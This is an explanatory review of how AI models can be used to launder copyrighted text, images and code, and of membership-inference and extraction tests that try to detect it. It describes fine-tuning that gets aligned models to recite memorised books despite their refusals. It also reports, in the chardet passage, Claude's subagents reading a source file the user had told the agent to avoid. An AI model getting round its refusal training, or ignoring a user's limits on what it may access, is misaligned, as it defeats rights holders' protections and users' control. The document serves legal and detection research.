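# Using AI models to launder protected content, and how it can be detected

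## What laundering protected content through a model means

Laundering protected content through an AI model means using the model to reuse protected material while deliberately hiding the source. Suppose a developer wants to train a language model on a publisher's encyclopedia without permission. The developer has another model rewrite every article as lyrical prose that keeps the facts but almost none of the wording, then trains the new model only on the rewrites. When the publisher complains, the developer replies that the original articles were never in the training data, which is true in a narrow sense.

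*Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines data laundering as rewriting protected text and training on the rewritten copies, called surrogates, which keep the meaning of the originals and replace them in training. The paper simulated this with Wikipedia articles standing in for a publisher's text, and the usual tests for training data then performed close to chance. In such a dispute, the publisher is the rights holder, meaning the person or body whose work someone may have used and who runs or commissions the test. The other party is the accused developer, who may be innocent.

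The definition turns on intent, and this separates laundering from ordinary things that models do. A model sometimes puts out a long passage of a newspaper article when nobody asked for it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, call this regurgitation, and they keep the word extraction for cases where a user sets out to get the copy. Accidental regurgitation exposes a source, so it is close to the opposite of laundering. Nor is it laundering when a model trained on a thousand articles about volcanoes can explain what magma is. The model has picked up facts, which copyright does not cover. (Whether the copying that training requires was itself lawful is a separate question, which American courts treat under the doctrine of fair use.)

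No statistical test can establish intent. As Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, a developer might rewrite training text to satisfy a privacy rule or a contract. At best, a test shows that the model trained on the work in some form. Evidence that somebody meant to hide this would have to come from emails, logs or the lack of any other explanation.

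### What a copyright claimant has to show

Most of the research assumes United States law, under which a claimant must prove that they own a copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work. The Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement—Elements—Ownership and Copying* sets out both elements in model wording that federal trial judges in the western states adapt for juries. If the claimant proves both, the defendant can still raise a defence such as fair use.

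Witnesses to copying are rare, so the law accepts indirect proof. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright*, a claimant without direct evidence such as an admission can prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Similarities that are striking enough can also support an inference of copying. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reviews the case law on both requirements. Access requires only a reasonable possibility that the defendant saw the work, but without it courts tend to attribute even an uncanny resemblance to coincidence. One test of similarity is whether an ordinary observer would find the same aesthetic appeal in both works. For software, courts following *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) first remove ideas, processes and stock elements, then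 compare what remains. All of this requires that a judge be able to compare the two works directly.

The comparison covers only protected expression, meaning the particular words, images or code, and not the ideas, facts or functions behind them. Copyright stops there because it is meant to reward authors for what they make without giving them control of raw material that everyone needs. For example, nobody should need a license to state the date of an eruption, or to use the idea of two feuding families whose children fall in love.

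That second example is roughly the plot at issue in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a 1930 case that *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) quotes as still governing. The court reasoned that protection cannot end at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". But one can describe any story in more and more general terms, and protection ends at some level of generality that no formula determines.

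A laundered rewrite falls somewhere on that scale, and nobody can say in advance exactly where. A novel retold scene by scene with the same characters may well infringe, even if no sentence survives. A lyrical version of an encyclopedia entry might keep little beyond the facts, and paraphrasing facts may be plagiarism without being infringement, as Chen and colleagues note. Laundering is therefore distinct from infringement, and a thoroughly laundered work may leave nothing infringing in the final model's output. The earlier copying is still a possible infringement, since somebody had to have a copy of the original to rewrite it.

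### How training leaves a trace

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the weights start out random. Training repeatedly shows the model examples, measures how well it does on them and makes small adjustments to the weights that improve the result. With text, the task is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained on fairy tales will give a high probability to "time" after "once upon a".

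Loss measures how badly a model's predictions went. For a passage, it is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that point is about 0.1, and if it gave a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts. It also lowers the loss on unseen texts, which is the goal, but the loss often falls further on the exact training texts than on comparable unseen ones. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text or image was in a model's training data, mostly relies on this difference. A surrogate makes this test less reliable because training on the lyrical version lowers the loss on that version's words, and much less on the encyclopedia's own sentences.

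Low loss on a passage is weak evidence that the model trained on it, because some text, such as a standard legal disclaimer or a proverb, is easy to predict either way. Memorisation is a stronger condition, in which the weights encode specific training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in a definition meant for lawyers, say a model has memorised a piece of training data when one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. On their account, memorisation happens during training, and a regurgitated passage is only a symptom of it. Much of what a model learns is not memorised in this sense.

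Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous general corpus, typically using each text only once, according to Ertan and colleagues. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning often involves several passes over the data, so it tends to leave a clearer trace of each text. The laundering experiments by Li and colleagues and by Ertan and colleagues both used fine-tuned models. It is uncertain how far their results apply to one laundered book among trillions of tokens of pre-training text, though the trace there would presumably be even fainter.

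### Four routes

In the opening case, data laundering means rewriting a work before training on it. A person can rewrite the text, or software can translate it into another language and back, but a language model can do the rewriting at scale. The method is attractive because the rewrite keeps its value as training material. Ertan and colleagues define a rewrite as equivalent to the original only if it keeps the meaning and a model trained on it is about as useful as one trained on the original. Rewriting mainly hides access to the original. A search of the training set won't find the original, and the model shows no sign of having been trained on its wording. Similarity also weakens, because a model that was never trained on a sentence is unlikely to reproduce it.

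A developer can also disguise the training samples, or put another model between the protected work and the final model. *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the disguise on image generators that learn from a compressed code for each picture instead of its pixels. Two pictures can look nothing alike and still have nearly the same code, so training on an innocent-looking picture has much the same effect as training on the protected one. In the experiments, disguised pictures taught a generator to produce recognisable versions of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Inspecting such a dataset by eye would not reveal that the developer had access to the protected work, but the similarity is still visible in the output.

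Adding a second model further obscures the link to the original work. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, and Mukherjee and Chang describe chains of models in which each trains on the filtered outputs of the one before. They use "copyright laundering" only for this arrangement, which is narrower than the use here. The model that trained on the original work is several steps back in the chain, and any overlap in the last model's output looks like coincidence, so the chain obscures both access and similarity. Mukherjee and Chang make a legal argument and do not test how much of a given work survives such a chain.

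A model may already have memorised the protected work. Commercial models go through a further stage of training, usually called alignment, which among other things teaches them to refuse requests to recite books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that the aligned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from the 81 test books. After being fine-tuned on an innocuous writing task, the models studied reproduced single passages of more than 460 words. The paper concludes that alignment hides memorisation without removing it.

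Someone who uses fine-tuning or clever prompts to get a protected text out of a model has laundered it in the sense that their access to it is hidden, because they queried a model and may never have held the book. If the text comes out word for word, the similarity is obvious unless they reword it afterwards. Rights holders can use the same technique to gather evidence of what a developer's safeguards were hiding.

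In the last route, a model or agent rewrites the work directly, with no training step. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run programs and correct its own errors. The clearest cases involve software. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic code laundering as producing a derived program that keeps the tested capabilities of the original while reducing the similarity that would distinguish derivation from independent work. The agent may rename everything, reorganise the modules or move the program to another language. Hu, Pu and colleagues stress that the result is still derived from the original, however little evidence of that remains.

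Clean-room engineering has long been the honest way to replace a program. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that never sees the original code builds from the specification. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, observe that a coding agent removes this separation, since the agent that writes the new code can also read the old. In their experiments, the original stayed in the agent's workspace throughout. Hu and colleagues hid the original after the agent had turned it into specifications. This looks more like a clean room, but the same agent studied the original and wrote the replacement.

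This route hides the output's similarity to the original. Access to the original is often not in dispute, as in the 2026 quarrel over chardet, a Python library whose maintainer released an agent-written version under a new licence. The hard part is telling a rewrite from an independent implementation, a program written for the same task without the original at hand, because two programs that do the same job will resemble each other anyway.

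### Reading a detection score

Rights holders usually have black-box access, meaning they can query a model but cannot see its weights or training data. Ertan and colleagues' definition of black-box access includes the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which a tester needs to compute a loss. A service that returns only finished text gives the tester less information.

Whatever access the tester has to the model, a test normally gives each work a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a match. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the test catches at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags.

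In a hypothetical example, a test scores ten texts from 1 to 10, and five of the texts were in the training data. A higher score means that the text looks more like training data. The five training texts score 10, 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the other five score 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1.

| Flag every text scoring at least | Training texts caught | Innocent texts flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
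|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more training texts but also wrongly flags more texts that were not used in training. AUC, which some papers write as AUROC, summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text that was not used in training. The example has 25 such pairs, and the training text scores higher in 19, so the AUC is 0.76. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.0.

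An AUC of 0.76 is an average that includes thresholds no court should accept, such as one that falsely flags two in five innocent texts. Li and colleagues make this point and therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 5%. A test that flags works at random would score 5% on this measure, because it flags real and innocent cases at the same rate. A test can have an AUC well above 0.5 and still catch few real cases when few false accusations are allowed.

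The threshold also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the disputed work. This is difficult because, as Ertan and colleagues note, the right value depends on the model, the dataset and how predictable the text is. A threshold set on news articles may wrongly flag legal boilerplate, whose loss is low for reasons unrelated to training. The tester would then report a false positive rate that does not apply to the disputed text.

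Researchers use the same figures when they compare programs. The two groups are then rewrites of an original and other programs, and the result depends heavily on which other programs they choose. A rewritten video player is easy to tell from an unrelated accounting package, so a high AUC on that comparison doesn't show whether the test could tell the rewrite from a video player that somebody wrote independently.

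## Three views on whether laundering can be proved

Detection scores are meaningful only if using a work leaves a measurable trace. People who study laundering disagree about whether any such trace is strong enough to convince a court. Some researchers think a model's behaviour will reveal what it was trained on if testers query it in the right way. Others think a developer who wants to hide its training data can defeat such tests, so rights holders need other evidence or a rule requiring developers to account for that data. Several lawyers and software authors argue that if none of the protected expression survives, there is nothing to detect and no laundering has taken place.

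### A model's behaviour can prove use

Li and colleagues argue that the usual tests fail on laundered text because the tester queries the model with the originals. The encyclopedia's publisher doesn't have the rewrites and can't realistically reconstruct them. But it can rewrite its own articles in different styles and test each on the model, looking for a style close enough to the laundered text that the model responds as if it had been trained on the results.

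The publisher rewrites the disputed articles and, in the same way, comparable articles that the model cannot have seen. If the style is just easy for the model to predict, its loss should fall on both sets, so only a gap between them counts as evidence.

A search for the rewriting that makes the publisher's case look strongest might turn up apparent evidence of laundering even if the developer did nothing. To test for this, Li and colleagues ran their method on a model that had trained on neither the articles nor any rewrite of them, and the search found nothing. They are less careful about searches that come up empty, which they treat as a sign that no laundering took place, though the search may never have tried the right kind of rewrite. They concede that their list of styles, borrowed from linguistics, does not cover every rewrite a developer might choose.

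If a model will produce the protected text, the argument no longer depends on a small difference in loss. Developers have long denied that their models contain the works they trained on. OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement that year. Liu and colleagues dispute this. They report that their fine-tuned models reproduced long passages of books from prompts that only summarised the plot. They did not count wording taken from the summaries, and the models still reproduced passages when the fine-tuning data came from a different author. They conclude that the words were already in the weights, and call their results "compelling evidence that model weights store copies".

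Cooper and Grimmelmann made the legal version of this argument in 2024. They argue that the tester has to show that the model outputs a passage too often for coincidence to explain.

If the weights do hold copies, they not only prove training but can also affect where a copyright owner can sue. Copyright is territorial, so a British court has no basis to hear a claim about copying that took place only in the United States. But a model that contains copies brings them into every country where the developer offers it. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court held that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues think the court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies.

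### Behavioural tests fail against a developer who hides

Ertan and colleagues model a court dispute with a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor has a suspect text and can query the model. The developer controls the training data and can paraphrase it before training. The judge must decide, without seeing that data, whether the model was trained on the text, since trade secrecy, privacy law or contracts may keep the data closed even in litigation. The decision therefore depends on comparing a score with a threshold.

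A usable test in this setting has to be robust, which Ertan and colleagues define as giving nearly the same score to a text and to any rewrite that keeps its meaning. If A(*x*) is a model's score for the text *x*, and T(*x*) is a rewrite of it, then |A(*x*) − A(T(*x*))| must stay below some margin ε. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and the margin is 0.1, a text that scores 0.75 still counts as a match after any such rewrite, because the rewrite must score above 0.65. Likewise, if a developer trained on the rewrite and the rewrite scores 0.75, a robust test would also flag the rights holder's original.

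Existing tests don't reliably prove laundering. Ertan and colleagues cite *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) for the rule that American courts require technical evidence to be reliable. They argue that evidence the accused can spoil by paraphrasing doesn't meet this requirement, even if it works well against a developer who doesn't try to evade detection. They offer this as a technical model of the dispute, not as a new legal standard.

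They accept that paraphrasing leaves some signal behind, especially when fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. But rewriting also shifts the scores, so a threshold set on ordinary text becomes unstable. They conclude that membership inference is insufficient on its own. They also note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), an American case about training on books, the court considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. It relied on documents and the company's admissions, and a developer that launders its data will presumably admit less.

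Mukherjee and Chang think the difficulty goes beyond any one test. They describe copyright law as an "evidence machine" that runs on "visible, comparable artifacts". Judges have mostly ignored how the defendant made a work, unless the process itself involved an infringing copy. A launderer builds a chain of models because it may leave judges nothing to compare.

They consider several repairs within existing law and find each one inadequate. Hardly any laundered work would meet the standard if courts demanded a more striking resemblance. Accepting a vaguer one would punish coincidental similarities, because the output of a model trained on much of the internet will slightly resemble many works. Sanctions for destroying evidence apply to people who had a duty to keep it, whereas a launderer ensures from the start that the evidence never exists. The European Union's AI Act requires developers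 of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but an author would still have to trace one novel through several generations of models.

Mukherjee and Chang would therefore have courts examine a model's lineage instead of its similarity to the work. If a court found that training one model infringed copyright, it would presume that models derived mainly from that model were tainted too, unless their developers showed otherwise. The developers hold the records, so they can prove a model's origins most easily. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that copyright law has no such rule at present.

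### Without surviving expression there is nothing to detect

Dan Blanchard maintains chardet, a library that detects which character encoding a text file uses. He had Anthropic's model Claude write the new version, which he released under the permissive MIT licence. The old code was under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Critics said Blanchard had shown how anyone could launder a copyleft licence into a permissive one.

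Blanchard answers that the legal question concerns the output, not the tool. He argues that clean-room engineering makes a lawsuit easier to defend but that the law doesn't require it. If nobody can show substantial similarity in what copyright protects, he says, it doesn't matter how the new code was made. He contends that the old and new code would share nothing protectable after the filtering that *Altai* calls for. Google and a Firefox developer built their own encoding detectors without chardet's code and arrived at the same basic techniques, which suggests that those techniques come from the problem rather than from chardet. He also cites *Sony v. Connectix*, in which the defendant copied Sony's code during development and still won on fair use because the finished product contained no infringing material.

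He calls the worry about copyleft legitimate, but says that AI has only made an old and lawful practice easier. Compaq reimplemented the basic software of the IBM PC in 1982, and the GNU project reimplemented Unix with contributors who had seen the original. "Laundering" is an awkward word for Blanchard's case because it implies hiding the source, but he kept the library's name and published the transcripts of the rewrite. The transcripts include a session in which Claude's subagents, helper agents it launches for subtasks, read an old source file that he had told it to avoid. He concedes that Claude had been trained on the old code.

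Blanchard has an obvious stake in the answer, but Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, has no evident reason to want a way around the licence. In a March comment that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Fontana saw no current basis for concluding that the new version must carry the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody, including the library's creator, Mark Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable expression that persisted from earlier versions. Nor had anyone put forward another workable theory of how the release broke the licence. Fontana said this was not legal advice, and his wording leaves open that someone could find such expression or offer such a theory later.

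In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, and that researchers should assess a model's outputs instead. They suggest that an encrypted PDF is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, even though it contains the same information as the readable file.

Their account also implies that laundered fiction may leave a good deal to detect, because a novel has thick protection. A news report that mainly conveys facts has thin protection, which covers only literal or nearly identical copying.

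Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, consider the harder case of a model that reproduces a protected text only some of the time. They expect American courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work "if, and only if" someone can extract it with relatively little effort. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if the user types it in, so nobody would say that Word contains the play. By contrast, one of Meta's models will reliably continue the first *Harry Potter* book from a short passage, and Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy there. When a work comes out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, they think the model holds ingredients, and "a collection of ingredients is not an end product". Under this rule, a model trained only on thorough rewrites would probably not count as a copy of the originals.

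Lemley and Cooper predict this rule without liking it. A model that counts as a copy infringes on its face even if nobody ever gets the text out of it, although fair use or another defence might still excuse it. Companies that publish their weights would face more liability than companies that keep similar models on their own servers, because each download makes another copy. They see no policy reason for that difference. The legal status of a model could also change whenever researchers found a better extraction method. They would prefer a rule about whether the outputs infringe, which is close to what Haviv and colleagues want, but they doubt that it is current American law. (Lemley discloses having represented the defendants in some of the cases the article discusses, including *Bartz*, and having no clients as of July 2026.)

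### Where the views part

Both Li and colleagues and Ertan and colleagues found that rewriting weakens tests that query a model with the original text. They disagree about whether enough signal survives for a tester who adapts. Ertan and colleagues used only original texts as queries and left pooling scores over many paraphrases to future work. The search that Li and colleagues published in April 2026 is a step in that direction. But Ertan and colleagues also set aside methods that recalibrate for each model, because those raise separate questions about admissibility. A procedure that keeps adjusting until the score is high will be harder to defend before a judge than a fixed one, and its value in court will depend on how rarely it flags innocent developers.

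The dispute over extraction is mostly about what to call the result. If a model recites pages of a novel, few would deny that it learned from that text in some form. Haviv and colleagues deny that this shows a copy inside the model, because whoever extracts the text brings prior knowledge and effort to the task, much as a technician might reconstruct a deleted file. Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt only affects whether text the model has already memorised comes out, and that a properly designed test rules out the prompt as the source of the words. But they do not go as far as Liu and colleagues, because they think a model can memorise a text in the technical sense without holding a copy in the legal sense. The dispute matters little to a rights holder who only wants to prove that a model was trained on their work, but a great deal to one who wants a court to treat the model itself as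 infringing.

Blanchard's defence relies on how little the new code resembles the old, while Moumoula and colleagues deny that low similarity shows independence. Both could be right, because a program can derive from another without containing its protected expression. Blanchard needs to show only that the new code contains none of that expression, whatever its history. If courts followed Mukherjee and Chang and considered a program's lineage even when the output shows no trace of it, a reliable way to tell derived work from independent work would become much more important.

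The parties also disagree about whether anyone can check that a work has been removed from a model. Mukherjee and Chang would let a developer clear a tainted model through verifiable unlearning, which means changing the model so that others can confirm it behaves as if it had never used the work. Lemley and Cooper consider complete removal very difficult and perhaps impossible. They add that new extraction methods keep exposing text that older ones missed, so it is hard to be confident that a model has not memorised a given work. If they are right, unlearning would be a weak defence, and a developer would have to prove an independent lineage or rebuild the model.

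Because the evidence is weak, it matters who has to produce it. Fontana and Blanchard expect the accuser to point to surviving expression. Liu and colleagues think that once a rights holder shows copies in a model, the developer must find an exception in the law of each country where it offers the model. Mukherjee and Chang would shift the burden to the developer without any such showing, based on the ruling against the earlier model. They acknowledge Lemley's 2017 warning that a strict rule of this kind could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. But they argue that laundering leaves no other realistic way to prove the case, and that developers could still rebut the presumption. Blanchard had transcripts and could show which old files his agent had read. A presumption would give other developers a reason to keep such records.

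## Membership inference when the training text has been rewritten

Without a developer's records, a rights holder has to work from the model's behaviour. Membership inference is the most studied way to do this, and a developer can try to defeat it by training only on surrogates. Two 2026 papers measured how well that tactic works. Li and colleagues report that it reduced a perfect test almost to chance, while Ertan and colleagues report that it made mediocre tests worse. Much of the difference comes from how intensively each group trained its models.

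### How the tests score a text

The simplest test uses the model's loss on the disputed text. For a text *x* of *n* tokens,

loss(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it, and Σ adds up all *n* terms. The lower the loss, the more the text looks like training data.

A proverb can have a low loss without being training data, so most other tests correct for how predictable a text is. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SOFT* that these tests differ mainly in the correction they use.

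One option is a second language model, called a reference model, which ideally never trained on the disputed text:

ratio(*x*) = loss of suspect model on *x* / loss of reference model on *x*

Suppose the suspect model has a loss of 0.5 on a proverb and 1.5 on an obscure article, while the reference model has losses of 0.5 and 3.0. The proverb has the lower loss, but the article has the lower ratio of suspect loss to reference loss (0.5 against 1.0), so it looks more like training data. The ratio can also fall for texts the model wasn't trained on. A model fine-tuned on medical abstracts gets better at all medical abstracts, including those outside its training data, so the tester still needs comparable texts that weren't used in training to set a threshold.

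A correction that takes less compute is to divide the total loss by the text's compressed size, measured with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so a low loss on it is weaker evidence of membership. But zlib only detects repetition within the text, so this doesn't correct for the low loss of a famous proverb.

Min-K% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens in a text, for example the bottom 20%. Any model can predict "of the", but an unusual surname is hard to predict unless it appeared in the training data. The test can still wrongly flag an unseen text as training data if it has few uncommon words.

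ReCall measures the text twice, once alone and once after a prefix of passages that were not in the training data:

ReCall(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | prefix) / log *p*(*x*)

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio falls when the prefix makes the text easier to predict. Putting similar passages before an unseen article often does this, because they give the model context. They help less with an article the model has already learned, so its ratio stays higher.

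All five tests need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. The tester gives the model the opening of a work, collects many continuations and checks how much of the real wording appears in them. On several benchmarks this test matched or beat tests with fuller access to the model, and it improved with more continuations. It worked less well on newer models of the time, such as GPT-4o.

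Averaging over a whole text can also hide the signal, according to *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026). In its data, about 1.8% of tokens showed extreme differences between the suspect and reference models. These were mostly specialist terms that the suspect model had learned from the field as a whole, so they appeared both in texts used for training and in texts that weren't. The paper's test slides a short window along the text and counts the windows in which the suspect model predicts the text better than the reference model, ignoring by how much. It beat every older test in the comparison.

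### How far the scores fall

Li and colleagues took 200 Wikipedia articles that their models had not seen and kept half of them out of training for comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, on original articles and another on lyrical rewrites by GPT-4o, then queried both copies with the originals.

On the copy trained on the original articles, the plain loss test separated used from unused articles perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. On the copy trained on rewrites, its AUC was 0.539. The reference-model test held up best, but its AUC still fell from 0.971 to 0.603. At a false positive rate of 5%, the loss test caught every training article on the first copy and 4% on the second, slightly fewer than random flagging would.

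The fall is steep partly because the starting point was high. The model trained on the same 100 articles thirty times, after which almost any test could recognise them. Lyrical prose is also one of the styles that make training on the original articles hardest to detect. Li and colleagues tried 23 styles on Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, and averaged the AUC of five tests that used the original articles. The average was 0.540 for lyrical prose and 0.525 for a mock research paper, but 0.793 for a news report and 0.792 for a new encyclopedia entry. Presumably the plainer rewrites kept more of the original phrasing.

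Ertan and colleagues trained more lightly, fine-tuning LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on five kinds of text with three passes over the data. In their main experiment they used LoRA, a common method that reduces computing requirements by leaving the model's existing weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

The rewriting system, SAGE, has a language model rewrite the prose but leaves headings, citations and code unchanged. It favours versions that keep the most meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. A harsher variant also drops the headings and replaces names, numbers and dates with placeholders.

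They ran nine tests on the original texts. One was a control that used only each text's vocabulary and never queried the model. It scored close to 0.5, so the used and unused texts did not differ in any obvious way. The table gives the average of the other eight.

| Dataset | AUC, original | AUC, paraphrase | AUC, facts removed | True positives, original | True positives, paraphrase | True positives, facts removed |
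|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Web pages | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Hacker News | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| PubMed | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The true positive rates are measured at a false positive rate of 1%, where random flagging would catch 1% of the training texts. The average test was therefore weak before rewriting and close to useless once the facts were gone.

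Laundering is useful only if the model still learns something from the surrogates. To check this, Ertan and colleagues asked each model 325 questions per dataset about the training material, and three other language models scored the answers out of 100. The last three columns show how many points each kind of fine-tuning added.

| Dataset | Score before fine-tuning | Gain from original | Gain from paraphrase | Gain with facts removed |
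|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 45.7 | +1.3 | +7.4 | +7.1 |
| Wikipedia | 46.6 | +1.7 | +8.0 | +2.4 |
| Web pages | 45.1 | +6.5 | +4.3 | +0.1 |
| Hacker News | 42.1 | +2.9 | +3.8 | −2.8 |
| PubMed | 53.9 | +2.0 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| Average | 46.7 | +2.9 | +6.1 | +2.6 |

Models trained on paraphrases scored higher on average than models trained on the originals. Ertan and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing keeps the model from relying too much on exact phrasing and helps it learn the meaning. They conclude that neither kind of rewriting makes the data less useful.

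That seems right for plain paraphrase, although the measure is coarse, since ordinary fine-tuning gained only about three points on average. It's doubtful for the harsher variant, which removes the facts. Training on web pages rewritten this way left the model where it started, and training on Hacker News discussions left it slightly worse. In those two cases, hiding the source this thoroughly would also have removed most of the text's value for training.

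### The signal that survives

The average across the eight tests understates what a competent tester could do, because the reference-model test was much better than the others. With LoRA, it detected 12% to 20% of the original training texts at a 1% false positive rate, and 3% to 8% after paraphrasing.

Results differ under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights. The average AUC was at least 0.96 on original text, 0.79 to 0.86 after paraphrasing, and 0.63 to 0.73 with the facts removed. Ertan and colleagues summarize the remaining signal as an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8.

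The reference-model test detected between 75% and 97% of the training texts after paraphrasing, at a 1% false positive rate. With the facts removed, it still detected between 18% and 60%.

The rewriting system probably helps explain this, since it left headings and citations unchanged and its paraphrases still shared some words with the originals. The tests mostly responded to wording, and names and dates seem to matter less. When Ertan and colleagues removed the facts from the original texts without paraphrasing anything, the average AUC under full fine-tuning stayed between 0.91 and 0.95.

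Ertan and colleagues argue that rewriting makes a fixed threshold unstable, and the results of the plain loss test support this. Under full fine-tuning, the test detected nearly all of the original training texts, but only 45% of the paraphrased texts from Hacker News and 7% of those from web pages. A tester who didn't know which kind of rewriting the developer had used could not tell how much weight to give a negative result. The argument applies less to the reference-model test, whose results were much more consistent.

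Suppose a rights holder tests 1,000 works, of which the developer used 100. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test wrongly flags 9 of the 900 unused works. If the developer trained on the originals with LoRA, the PubMed average implies that the test also flags 6 of the used works, so 9 of the 15 flagged works are false positives. If the developer trained on paraphrases, the test flags only 2 of the used works but still wrongly flags 9 unused ones, so 9 of the 11 flagged works are false positives.

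The PubMed results for the reference-model test give a different balance:

| Test and type of fine-tuning | Training text | Used works flagged | Unused works flagged | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests, LoRA | Original | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Average of eight tests, LoRA | Paraphrase | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Reference model, LoRA | Original | 19 | 9 | 68% |
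| Reference model, LoRA | Paraphrase | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| Reference model, full fine-tuning | Paraphrase | 79 | 9 | 90% |
| Reference model, full fine-tuning | Facts removed | 60 | 9 | 87% |

All of these shares would fall if the developer had used 10 of the works instead of 100. They also depend on the tester having held false positives to 1%, which may be impossible to confirm in a live dispute.

The accused developer chooses the training method. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning and leaves a fainter trace, so a launderer has little reason to adjust all the weights unless the results are noticeably better. Pre-training leaves hardly any trace for these tests to find. Zhang and colleagues found that most of them performed close to chance on pre-trained models, even with unaltered text. A single pass of full fine-tuning raised the scores considerably.

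### An earlier defence and its correction

Zhang and colleagues had already reported in June 2025 that paraphrasing could defeat these tests almost completely. They wanted to protect privacy when companies fine-tune models on medical or personal records. Their defence, also called SOFT, partly paraphrases only the training texts that are easiest to detect, which are those whose loss is below the model's average on a set of held-back texts.

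Across six datasets and ten membership inference tests on a fully fine-tuned Llama model, rewriting training text lowered the average AUC from 0.819 to 0.540. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 36% to about 3%. The model answered questions about the data almost as well as before, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When Ertan and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they found several errors in the published code. It added LoRA's extra weights to the model but trained all of the weights, then saved only the extra ones. The testing script couldn't use the saved weights, so it loaded the original pre-trained model instead. The tests ran on a model that had never been fine-tuned on the texts, so a near-chance score was inevitable.

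Ertan and colleagues rebuilt the training and testing code but kept the method for choosing and rewriting texts. With the errors fixed, the tests caught 85% or 86% of the training texts on average at 1% false positives, far more than the earlier 3% and closer to the 95% caught with no defence. They could not work out how Zhang and colleagues had obtained high scores for the undefended model, because the faulty code would have produced near-chance scores there too.

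The same doubt applies to an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues had the tester paraphrase the queries as a countermeasure. On arXiv papers, this raised the true positive rate at 1% false positives from about 3% to about 14%, although the AUC barely changed. If the faulty code produced these rates, they could be too high or too low.

The episode also matters for other results, because a score near 0.5 looks the same whether the rewriting worked or the tester queried the wrong model. Researchers who claim to have hidden training data should therefore show that their tests still work on the undefended model, loaded in the same way. Ertan and colleagues include that comparison.

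### Guessing the style of the rewrite

Li and colleagues propose that rights holders use a search called synthesis data reversion. It looks for a rewriting style close to that of the surrogates, then applies the ordinary tests to the rights holder's own articles rewritten in that style.

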